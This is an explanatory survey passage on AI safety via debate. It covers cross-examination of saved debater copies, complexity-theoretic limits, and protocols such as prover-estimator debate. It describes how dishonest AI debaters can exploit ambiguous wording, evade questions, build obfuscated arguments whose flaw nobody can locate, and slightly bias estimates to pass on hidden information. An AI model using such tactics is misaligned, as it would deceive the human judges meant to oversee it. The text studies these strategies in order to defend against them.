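The conclusion is wrong. As in the ice-cube puzzle, the total displacement depends on weight, which hardly changes because the escaping air weighs almost nothing. But the ice alone does take up more room below the waterline, because it now fills space it used to share with the air. "The iceberg's displacement" therefore increases if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but hardly changes if it includes the air. The dishonest debater could mean the ice alone when the opponent questioned the increase, and the ice and air together when the opponent questioned the overflow.

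Other words in this dispute are just as ambiguous. "Weight" can mean mass times gravity or the net downward force, which is slightly smaller because air also buoys the iceberg. "Displacement" can refer to air as well as water. Barnes and colleagues note that any of these differences could decide whether a statement is correct.

Without cross-examination, the honest debater could ask for clarification or tell the judge that the opponent was using the phrase differently than before. This worked only some of the time, and the team expected it to work less well for concepts harder than volume. With cross-examination, the honest debater asks a saved copy of the opponent whether the displacement in question is that of the ice and air below the waterline or of the ice alone. The copy can reply in three ways.

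- **Only the ice.** The honest debater accepts that this displacement increases and attacks the step from there to the overflow, which requires the total displacement to increase.
- **The ice and the air.** The honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air does not sink but escapes.
- **Neither, or no answer.** The honest debater rephrases the question to meet the copy's complaint. If the copy still avoids it, the honest debater quotes the exchange to show the judge that the opponent is being evasive.

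The last case is the least secure, because a judge who knows no physics has to tell evasion from a fair complaint about a badly worded question. Barnes and colleagues say only that they hope the quotation will be enough. They do point out that a debater who would not say whether a claim is true cannot easily rely on it later, because the opponent can quote the refusal.

### What the copy knows

The 2019 rules set out the procedure in detail.

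1. The system keeps a copy of each debater as it was right after writing a claim, an objection or an earlier answer under cross-examination.
2. The opponent picks one of these texts and writes a question about it, of at most 200 characters.
3. The copy that wrote the text answers in at most 200 characters. It knows nothing that happened afterwards.
4. The opponent can ask the question a moderate number of times, for instance ten, and choose which answer to show.
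5. The question and answer go into the round in place of an argument by the opponent, with a label telling the judge who answered.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends no time on exchanges that nobody quotes. In the primes debate, the honest debater asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means above 5 and up to 10. The honest debater then quotes this answer and objects that the range contains only one prime. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have objected to how the two counts add up.

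The method works because a debater in the live debate can choose the meaning that protects the part of its argument under attack, while the copy has to guess which part the honest debater will attack. If all copies give the same answer, the debater has in effect committed to one meaning, and the honest debater can attack whatever that meaning makes false. If the answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge two conflicting ones. In the interview with Filan, Barnes said that saved copies had made debate "feel a lot more promising", because they force a debater to have a consistent story. A debater can also use the copies to make its opponent take positions early, which gives the judge claims that both sides accept.

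Saved copies are easy to obtain when the debaters are language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their 2023 work on debaters with limited computing power, point out that one can query the same model with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its input. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a version in which a debater erases its opponent's memory of the current debate, asks it whether a proposition is true or false, and brings the answer back into the debate.

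The wording of a question may weaken the method by revealing which part of the argument is under attack, so a neutral question asked early is safer than a pointed one asked late. The right to ask ten times helps dishonest questioners as well as honest ones. If an honest debater words an answer badly 5% of the time, ten attempts give its opponent a 40% chance of at least one bad answer to quote.

### A computation too large to describe

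Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination extends what debate can settle in theory from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. The original game cannot go beyond PSPACE because its transcript must be short enough for the judge to read, and a computer with enough memory to hold the transcript can find the best moves by trying every continuation.

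Their argument starts with a computation of 2ⁿ steps. At each step, the computer's state (the full contents of its memory) is larger than the judge could read in the whole debate. The dishonest debater gives a false final state and supports it by describing the state at the halfway point. If the dishonest debater could write out that halfway state in full, the honest debater would see which half contained an error, and recursion would narrow the dispute to a single step, as with the primes. But the state is too large, so the description has to be vague.

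This does little harm at the first split. The true starting state leads to one halfway state, while the false final state needs a different one. The two differ in at least one bit, so the honest debater asks for that bit and attacks the half that the answer makes false. After more splits, the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. Exponentially many exact middle states may fit some version of the beginning, and exponentially many may fit some version of the end, even if no state fits both. The honest debater then cannot find the faulty half with any feasible number of questions in the open debate.

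Now suppose the honest debater can question copies of the opponent from the start of the debate. For any bit of the state at any step, these copies give one answer more than half of the time. Together, these majority answers define a complete history of the computation, although nobody writes it down. If this history leads to a false final state, it must contain an illegal step, and the honest debater steers the recursion towards that step.

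A single step involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater states those bits as they are in the history, the judge sees that the step is illegal. If it changes one of them, the honest debater asks the early copies for that bit, and ten attempts will produce an answer that contradicts the changed bit at least once with a probability above 99.9%. Copies that split evenly on a bit do not help the dishonest debater either, because ten attempts will almost certainly produce both values.

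The same idea applies to an exponentially long proof. The debater who claims the proof exists must answer questions about single bits of it, and the opponent looks for a place where it fails. Barnes and Christiano hope that debate can reward the debater who gives the correct answer if there is an argument for it whose every step a person can understand, even if the whole argument is exponentially long.

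### Debaters who know everything the other knows

Like the PSPACE result, this one assumes unlimited computing power, because the honest debater has to find one illegal step among 2ⁿ. Barnes and Christiano later called the hope based on it overly optimistic, because real debaters may be unable to find the flaw. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) calls the result a strong theoretical argument for debate, but adds that no model will ever be arbitrarily strong. The practical difference between reaching NEXP and reaching a much smaller class may therefore be minimal.

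The argument also assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, including how the other's copies would answer. Otherwise, the honest debater could not tell where the illegal step lies in a history that nobody has written down. Barnes and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that both debaters are copies of one model. A reader of their post objected that two copies can still know different things. For example, if two copies of a person race to solve separate puzzles, each will learn little about the other's puzzle. Someone replied that the debaters could share their internal computations as well as their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), for example by consulting a single model twice. They considered this detail uncertain, but a smaller uncertainty than whether anything of this kind would work at all.

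Brown-Cohen and colleagues obtain a weaker result that does not need debaters with unlimited computing power. They define cross-examination as the right of the debaters and the judge to question independent copies that cannot communicate, and they let the judge read only selected parts of the debate. Without cross-examination, their protocol requires the judge to read entire states, so the judge's work grows with the memory that the computation uses. With cross-examination, the judge checks only the one step that a debater disputes, so its work no longer grows with memory. *Debate is efficient with your time* also calls this kind of single-step check "cross-examination", although it differs considerably from questioning a witness about what it meant.

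Another of the 2023 protocols uses isolated copies to produce fair random numbers. Some steps depend on human judgement, and people may disagree, so a debater states the probability that a person would say yes. A random draw then decides the outcome of the step. For the draw, each debater asks an isolated copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and keep the fractional part. If either number is truly random, so is the result, because the other copy cannot adjust its number in response.

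Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater leaves out a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. The opponent can stop the debate and send the study to human raters. If close to 75% of them find a clear flaw, the debater who left the study out wins. Otherwise, the opponent wins.

That small tolerance can also be misused in another way. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show mathematically that a debater can bias its estimates slightly, still win, and pass on information about a hidden fact unrelated to the question. Each round reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Cross-examination can expose a debater who changes its story, but a debater using this strategy never needs to change its story. Their partial remedy is to check for a persistent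 bias over several rounds, which requires extra work from the judge.

### Backtracking and partners for human players

Human debaters can't be copied, so the OpenAI team designed two substitutes for questioning an earlier copy. The simpler one is backtracking. If a debater gets an unexpected answer about an earlier statement, the players return to the round in which the opponent made that statement. The opponent confirms its answer, and they replay the debate from there. If a debate ends without backtracking, each player must have been able to predict every answer it wanted to use, so the effect is the same as if both had committed to their answers at the start.

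Backtracking requires the players to act in good faith. A player who expects to lose could backtrack forever, and the game could in principle take exponentially long. The players also have to tell each other enough about their arguments to avoid constant surprises. Barnes and colleagues thought relying on good faith was acceptable because backtracking only imitates a mechanism that would restrain AI debaters even without good faith.

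The other substitute, which the researchers had not tested, uses teams of two. Each debater has a partner, and both partners leave the room. The debaters can write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. Suppose a debater asks in round 5 what the opponent meant by a phrase in round 2. If the debater suspects that the answer depends on what has happened since round 2, they can challenge it. The opponent's partner then reads the debate and notes up to round 2 and answers the same question. The challenger's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from the opponent's partner. If the guess is right, the challenger's team wins the debate.

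Readers found several weaknesses in this design. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that thinks it has less than a 50% chance of winning with the judge should challenge even without a reason, and even if a wrong guess loses the debate. A challenge also lets the challenger's partner read more of the debate than the other partner has seen, so a team might challenge just to share information. If the rules allowed only one challenge, a dishonest team could use it early to deprive the honest team of it.

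One reader called the blind guess a fatal flaw and proposed a version with yes-or-no questions. The opponent and the opponent's partner both answer, and the challenger wins outright if they disagree. Nobody on the challenger's side has to read anything extra or guess. But the challenger could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people would answer it differently, like a harder version of whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound. The reader pointed out this weakness and had no remedy for it.

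Another commenter noticed that a dishonest pair could agree to answer "yes" every time, and suggested randomly reversing some questions, so that one player hears "Is it a dog?" and the other "Is it not a dog?". The person who proposed the yes-or-no version replied that a challenger who expects "yes" can word the question so that "yes" helps the challenger's case. Free-form answers avoid this trick, but then someone has to decide whether "dog" and "canine" count as the same answer.

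Obscure questions are still a danger when software copies replace the partners. Two runs of an honest model may answer such a question differently, and the questioner can ask ten times. The judge must then decide whether the contradiction matters to the dispute, and the dishonest debater will try to influence that decision.

Saved copies also do not help when the original question is vague. One reader gave the example of whether viruses are alive, which people resolved by studying the complications and no longer insisting on a yes or no answer. A member of the OpenAI team explained in the comments that a question asked within a debate means whatever a snapshot of its author would say it means. The team member was less sure how to define the question that starts the debate, because its human author may not yet know what they mean.

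### Why training may never settle

Barnes and colleagues also raised a problem with training. A dishonest debater does better if its copies all give the same answers, because the judge then sees no contradiction. It also does better if its opponent can't predict those answers, but the opponent is another copy of the same model, so both cannot happen at once.

They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose if they choose different moves, and they cannot agree on a move in secret. If a team always plays rock, the other team learns to play paper. If each player chooses at random, teammates match only a third of the time, and a team that always plays rock usually beats them. Whatever the two teams do, at least one of them has a reason to change. A shared secret coin toss would solve this, but the rules don't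 allow one.

Barnes and colleagues think that debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium for the same reason, and that models might behave erratically in training. This matters because Irving and colleagues based their hope on what debaters do in equilibrium. The protocols by Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly address this by guaranteeing that the honest strategy will usually win whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent never settles on one strategy. But the guarantee holds only for the computations covered by their theorems, and it doesn't show that training will find the honest strategy. The OpenAI team also worried that cross-examination might give dishonest debaters new ways to delay a debate or force a draw.

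### Inspecting the copy as well as questioning it

A debater could inspect a saved copy of its opponent as well as question it. Hubinger's 2020 overview describes a form of debate in which the debaters also have transparency tools, which are methods for working out what a model is computing internally. If one debater finds signs of deception or other dangerous reasoning in the other's copy, it can show them to the judge and win. The copies come from every stage of the debate, so it can inspect the opponent as it was at any earlier point.

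Hubinger doubted that this would be easy to train. The debater defending the less likely answer makes arguments it does not believe, so the rules would have to allow that kind of deception while forbidding the dangerous kind. The debaters would also have to learn how to inspect a model, what to look for, and that finding it wins debates. To learn what deception looks like, they would need examples of deceptive models, which the developer is trying to avoid creating.

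### No known test with AI models

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have let AI debaters question saved copies of each other, although a small study, or one that used a different name for the technique, could easily have been missed. The best-known experiments used other formats. Michael and colleagues ran free-text debates in which the judge took part. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, each in a full version and a version with only opening statements. Carro and colleagues had their debaters argue over three rounds. Research on training "provers" to convince "verifiers", such as *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), is closely related and might test the same principle.

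The main evidence for cross-examination is therefore the OpenAI team's experience. Barnes and colleagues wrote that it "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples, but gave no figures for this rule either. Their debaters were people, so they used a substitute for questioning an earlier copy. They also thought debaters might defeat cross-examination with some mixture of evasion and inconsistency.

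Copying a language model's earlier state only requires deleting text from its input, so the effort involved does not explain the lack of tests. The reason may be that most model experiments don't use recursion, and a judge who reads the whole debate can sometimes notice a shift in meaning without help. A fair test would run the same recursive debates with and without saved copies, and count how often honest debaters lose because of a careless answer and how often dishonest ones contradict themselves.

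## When neither debater can find the flaw

Recursion and cross-examination help an honest debater who knows where the opponent's argument goes wrong. But in December 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", whose flaw neither side can find. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can say which step is false. Barnes and Christiano had no solution. Irving and others had already raised the theoretical possibility years earlier, but Barnes and Christiano found that people arguing about physics in ordinary language could frequently produce such arguments, and that these were hard to tell from honest ones.

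### What the judge sees

Barnes and Christiano describe the dishonest argument by three properties.

- A small number of flawed steps makes it invalid.
- It is so large that a debater who searches it at random, or in any other naive way, will probably not reach a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

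This is harmful because an honest argument can look the same. It can be just as long and depend just as much on every step, and a dishonest debater can claim that it contains a flaw somewhere. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who thinks a flaw is unlikely and another who thinks one is likely. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct if it is not.

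The honest debater could still win by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one, so the problem arises only when the honest debater can't do this. The opponent might really have missed a flaw, or the honest debater might not know whether the opponent would have found one. The honest debater might also know that the opponent would have found one, but only from an intuition built on many examples, which they cannot pass on to the judge in a debate. Buhl and colleagues describe the result as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

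### A number that nobody can factor

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has made public. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents at Google DeepMind have made 1024-bit keys cheaper to attack, but that 2048-bit keys remain secure.

Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, a quick calculation that can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. To prove that the test is reliable, they argue that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the test is always right about composite numbers.

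The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. It chooses X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be true. The honest debater knows that at least one is false, but not which. A debater who always knew which half to attack could keep halving the range and find a factor after about a thousand splits, which would solve a problem that cryptographers rely on being hard. The dishonest debater can also say that one of the two steps in the honest debater's proof is wrong, and that it doesn't know which.

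Barnes and Christiano do not believe this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor of RSA-2048 is very weak evidence that none exists. Judges could learn to reject arguments that rely on such weak evidence. Other cases are less obvious, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

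### One false claim among a thousand

A construction in formal logic shows how a debater can hide a flaw at any depth. The expression P ⇒ Q means "if P, then Q" and is false only when P is true and Q is false.

Suppose the dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and claims both A and A ⇒ F, which together would prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of these two claims must be false, but neither debater knows which. The false one is A ⇒ F if A is true, and A if A is false.

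The dishonest debater now supports each claim in the same way, using two more statements, B and C, that are also 50% likely. It defends A by claiming B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. It defends A ⇒ F by claiming C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). Exactly one of these four claims is false.

| What is the case | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false, B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
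| A is true, C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true, C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If A, B and C are independent, each row has a 25% chance. The dishonest debater's choice to support A with B ⇒ A, rather than with B alone, matters because B ⇒ A is true whenever A is true, even if B is false. The true half of the argument therefore contains no false claims for the honest debater to find.

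Each further level doubles the number of claims at the bottom but still leaves only one of them false. If the honest debater can only guess which claim to recurse into next, its chance of reaching the false claim halves with every level.

| Levels of splitting | Claims at the bottom | Chance that a random path ends at the false one | Random debates for a better-than-even chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
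| 2 | 4 | 25% | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 22 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 710 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% | about 727,000 |

Cross-examination doesn't help, because every claim is clear and copies of the dishonest debater can all give the same answers. Scoring the debaters on the probabilities they give helps only a little. After ten levels, the honest debater would give each bottom claim a 99.9% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater would say 100%. The honest debater would score better in only about one debate in a thousand.

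### Icebergs, trains and a ball on a string

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for making such arguments in ordinary language. The debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough that assuming it helps support the answer even if the sub-claim is false. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeats the procedure for both of those claims. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that it can easily defend a falsehood.

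As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they were studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early branches it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easier way to find it than checking every claim.

They then looked for features that would identify these arguments. One candidate was that the argument doesn't follow the reasoning that led the debater to its answer. But honest experts also use shortcuts and intuitions that they have to replace when they explain themselves to a layperson. Another candidate was that the arguments are long and a single error can ruin them. The honest arguments turned out to have the same weakness. Two honest examples each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out.

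In these honest examples the debaters hardly disagreed about individual claims. The widest gap at the bottom of the recursion was between almost 100% and 96%. Such small doubts are enough for the dishonest side, because an argument that needs 30 independent steps to hold, each with a 96% chance, has only a 29% chance overall. For the honest debater to win on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Under the logarithmic score, an honest debater who says 99.9% has a better expected score than a dishonest one who says 96% only if the judge puts the claim's probability above about 98.9%. A layperson who is 95% sure of a correct statement about buoyancy would therefore side with the dishonest debater.

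The evidence that people can do this reliably is weaker than the logic. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" it, but had written several such arguments, looked them over and found them convincing. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes thought it plausible that the recipe fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. The honest debaters may also have relied too little on independent lines of evidence. Irving added that later experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem.

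*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* nevertheless says that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the human debates and is a likely outcome in some settings. A handful of examples written by people studying the problem can't show how often trained models would find the strategy, but they do make it unwise to assume that models won't.

Obfuscated arguments also appeared in free-text debates, including some in which one side explained and the other asked questions. It is less clear how much they helped dishonest debaters there, because free text allows easier tricks. The structured rules prevented most of those tricks, and a debater who can no longer dodge a question has more reason to give precise answers that nobody can check.

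### What limited debaters can settle

The results for PSPACE and NEXP assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a real debater, a trained model, would have clever ways of representing a problem and could unpack just the parts a judge needed to see. After meeting obfuscated arguments, they concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, one can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has the resources to verify.

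Debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only what lies in the complexity class MA, which theorists believe is much smaller than PSPACE. MA is named after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power but may lie, sends Arthur one proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, sometimes tossing coins to decide what to check. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if every true "yes" has a proof that Arthur accepts at least two-thirds of the time, and no proof of a false "yes" convinces him more than one-third of the time. Because Merlin must send the whole proof at once, he cannot use the exponentially large arguments that recursion was meant to handle.

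A debate can still support an argument too long for an unaided person if the conclusion can be wrong only when many steps are false, or if the argument is small compared with the computation available in training. For example, a judge might check ten random steps of a 1,000-step argument with a wrong conclusion. The judge has at least an 89% chance of finding a false step if the conclusion can be wrong only when at least 200 steps are false, but a 1% chance if the only flaw is a single false step. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind to support them.

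Experts often know more than they can prove to others. A physicist may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable, in a reasonable time, to write an argument that supports the same confidence and that a layperson can check step by step. Models may have the same difficulty with what they learned by finding patterns in data. The difficulty also arises in iterated distillation and amplification, a related proposal in which a model learns from answers assembled out of many sub-answers. The model may be unable to answer some of the sub-questions, and a supervisor can't always tell when this happens without working through every sub-answer.

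In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen (2024) models the gap between what a debater can answer and what a person can check. Suppose a debater uses heuristics to produce a solution made up of 1,000 answers, and a person would need 1,000 steps to check each one. Writing out every step takes a million steps. In a recursive debate, one debater lists the answers, the other disputes one, and the first writes out only the steps behind that answer, for a total of about 2,000. But the first debater can list answers to questions that neither debater can actually answer. If one answer is false and nobody knows which, the opponent may have to check all 1,000, which again takes a million steps.

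### Attempts to get around it

One reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The team agreed this was the obvious next step but expected the honest debater to have trouble proving its suspicion. In Barnes's example, a mechanics problem, an argument about forces looks suspicious to someone who has learned that arguments about energy are usually simpler. The opponent can claim to have learned the opposite, and a judge who has never solved such problems can't tell who is right. In quantum physics, Barnes would not know what a reasonable argument looks like. The suggestion works for RSA-2048, where the honest debater can explain why one task is harder than the other, but is weakest where the suspicion rests on experience.

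Another reader proposed that both debaters first write out their full arguments in language the judge can understand. During the debate, each could quote the other's text, and the honest debater would find either a contradiction or an unsupported claim. The reply was that this works, and is close to how one would probably run debate in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write down. This is again the restriction to MA. If the developer has the resources to check every step, a model trained to imitate a human checker could also read both arguments without any elaborate debate. The 2023 protocols by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also require arguments short enough to write out in full. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* points out that for a large change to a program, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

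Brown-Cohen's 2024 post explores a way to expose a debater who claims to know what it can't know. In the factoring case, the honest debater picks two secret primes, multiplies them and gives the product to a fresh copy of the opponent. If the copy claims that the new number has no factors in some range, the honest debater can refute it by revealing a factor in that range. This works only if the honest debater can make problems with known solutions and the opponent can't tell them from the real ones.

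Some problems don't allow this. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output. If a puzzle asks for an input that gives one prescribed output, making a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving one. But if the output can vary, the honest debater can make such a puzzle by picking an input and computing its output. It's hard to say which of these cases a dispute about melting icebergs resembles.

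A commenter also asked why the copy couldn't just answer "I don't know". The judge could treat that answer as evidence against the original argument only if it knew that the two problems were about equally difficult, and the post's side had no useful way to formalise this. They had more hope for milder cases, such as a request for the best option, where a debater offers the best answer it has found so far. The opponent can then be given more computing power, and if the answer changes, the first one was not good enough. This works poorly for factoring because a search can run for a very long time without any partial progress. Later protocols, including prover-estimator debate and the one in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), instead make a debater lose if its argument is too fragile.

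## Recursive debates that exclude fragile arguments

A dishonest debater can hide one false claim among a thousand only when the conclusion depends on nearly all of them. Since 2023, theorists have designed protocols that prevent this and still let an honest debater with limited computing power win. The first drops recursion and requires a debater to write out its whole argument. Two later protocols keep recursion but exclude arguments that a few mistakes could overturn, so they give no verdict on some true conclusions.

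### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen and colleagues called their 2023 method doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. One debater writes out every step of its argument, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and a human judge checks only that step. Their example is a model that drafts contracts. Every passage has to be right, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. But no developer can pay experts to read a whole contract for each training example. With debate, human judges read a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

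The guarantee requires an argument short enough to write out in full, and it weakens when the result is sensitive to human disagreement. The theorem treats each human answer as a random draw and assigns the task a number K such that, if every answer's probability shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result shifts by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with K squared. K can be as large as the number of steps, and the method saves judgements only when K is well below the square root of that number. Even for K = 1, the published protocol requires almost 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Proofs of this kind seldom try to keep such constants small, but a usable version would have to work with far fewer ratings.

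The 2026 proof that a judge needs to read very few bits also gives exact counts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the smallest possible number of bits debate query complexity. For a computation of a million logic gates, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 locate the alleged error, one is that gate's claimed output and two are its inputs. Little improvement is possible, because a judge has to read at least 20 bits if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, and choosing bits at random lowers this minimum by at most about three.

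Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether these counts hold for debaters with limited computing power, or when a step calls for human judgement rather than a logical check. With an obfuscated argument, the judge's reading takes little effort compared with finding the flaw, which somebody has to do before pointing to it.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) returns to recursive debate. The prover, Alice, makes and defends the argument, and the estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each of her claims is true. Bob doesn't have to know which claim is false, whereas a debater in the recursive debates of 2019 did.

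1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim to continue with. Bob's probability for it carries over to the next round.
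5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until the sub-claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice first earns a small reward proportional to the probability Bob gave her answer. Each later round compares Bob's probability for a claim with the probability that follows from his estimates for its sub-claims. If the two differ, Alice gains the difference if she predicted its direction correctly and loses it if she didn't. The last round compares Bob's probability with the person's verdict and scores Alice the same way.

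The stakes rise by a fixed factor ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and a single split, the opening reward is worth at most 1/16, the comparison after the split 1/4 and the final comparison 1. If Bob lies about a true claim, he has to contradict either an earlier estimate or, in the end, the human judge. Because later rounds are worth more, an honest Alice gains more from catching him than she lost before.

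The paper compares Bob to someone reviewing a large change to a program. Reviewers often can't find the bug by reading, but they can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. If the code has a bug that neither side can locate, Bob gives low probabilities to Alice's claims, and Alice can't show that any one of those probabilities is unreasonable.

### Why a hidden flaw stops paying

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 99 steps that must all hold. One of them is false, and neither debater can tell which.

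Bob can say that exactly one of the 99 steps is false and that each is equally likely to be false. The conclusion is then certainly false, and each step has a 98/99 chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing when they are compared after the split. Alice then picks a step and says that 98/99 is too low. In 98 cases out of 99, the step is true and Alice gains 1/99. In the remaining case, Alice loses 98/99. The average gain is zero, and calling the estimate too high does no better. To gain on average, Alice would have to know more than Bob about where the flaw is.

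The paper proves a general version of this. For any fixed Alice, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computing power than Alice and whose probabilities Alice can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. The proof starts with a Bob who considers every answer equally likely. Whenever a test within Alice's abilities separates Bob's estimates from the true answers, the proof corrects the estimates accordingly, until no such test is left. Nobody can run this procedure, because every correction requires knowing the true answers, so a suitable Bob has to be found through training.

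"Moderately more" also depends on how many sub-claims a split produces. The bound on Bob's size contains the factor 2³ᑫ for q sub-claims, because Bob has to consider every combination of answers. That factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10¹⁸ for twenty, so the theorem is useful only for small splits. The 99-step example works because its structure is simple enough for Bob to describe all the combinations in one sentence.

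### True arguments that look the same

Bob can give the same estimates when all 99 steps are true. An honest Alice then picks any step, says that 98/99 is too low, and gains 1/99. That is better than zero, but a developer could hardly tell it from the payoff of the obfuscated argument, and it is well below the 1/16 that an honest Alice earns from an honest Bob.

An argument from many separate pieces of evidence does better. Suppose a claim is true if a majority of 99 published papers support it, and 66 of them do. To deny the claim consistently, Bob has to pretend that 17 of the 66 do not support it. His estimate for an average supporting paper is then about 26 percentage points too low, and Alice gains that difference.

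| Alice's argument (one split, ρ = 4) | Bob's position | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| True, 66 of 99 papers support it | Agrees | 0.063 |
| True, 66 of 99 papers support it | Denies it | 0.26 |
| True, all 99 steps must hold | Denies it | 0.01 |
| False, all 99 steps must hold, nobody can find the false one | Denies it | 0 |

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls the property that separates these cases ρ-stability. Suppose the answer to each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, and the errors can occur in any pattern. The split into sub-claims is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ times ε. For the 99 steps, ρ is 99, because a 1/99 chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. For the 66 papers, ρ is about 4.

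If Alice can answer every sub-question and every split is stable, her average payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of splits between the question and the human verdict. Against a suitable Bob, an Alice who sometimes answers wrongly averages at most that amount multiplied by the share of correct answers, plus a small error term. A developer could therefore tell from Alice's average payoff whether training had worked. The signal is faint, though, because with ρ = 4 and three splits, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average of only 1/256 per debate, while the final round alone can change the payoff by as much as 1.

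The July 2026 version acknowledges an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The preprint defined stability by how likely a sub-claim is given the others, whereas the corrected definition uses each sub-claim's overall probability. Three authors who joined later, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and repaired the error. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, criticizes another part of the 2025 version, which obtained stability by a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence. Papers that share a flawed data set are not independent, and the judge can't verify independence. The corrected definition is safer in such cases because it allows mistakes to occur together.

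### Drawing a sub-claim at random

The same three theorists and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in October 2026. Li and colleagues noticed that ρ-stability is the same as fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists already used to measure how easily changing a few inputs can flip a result. Bob can use this quantity to decide where to look, so he no longer needs to estimate any probabilities.

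In each round, Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and answers every one. Her answers have to add up to the conclusion, or she loses. If the split is more sensitive than an agreed limit ρ, Bob demonstrates this and wins at once. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, and the debate continues with it. After d rounds a person judges the last sub-claim, and Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer.

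Li and colleagues use a majority vote as their example. Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a statistical assumption. If only half do, she has lied about a sixth of all the papers, and those are all among the two thirds she counted as support. If Bob draws one of the papers she counted, he has a 1/4 chance of finding a lie (1/6 divided by 2/3). Now suppose Alice claims that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. A single lie would reverse the majority, so Bob might have to check all 50. Under a limit of 4, Alice loses without anyone reading a paper.

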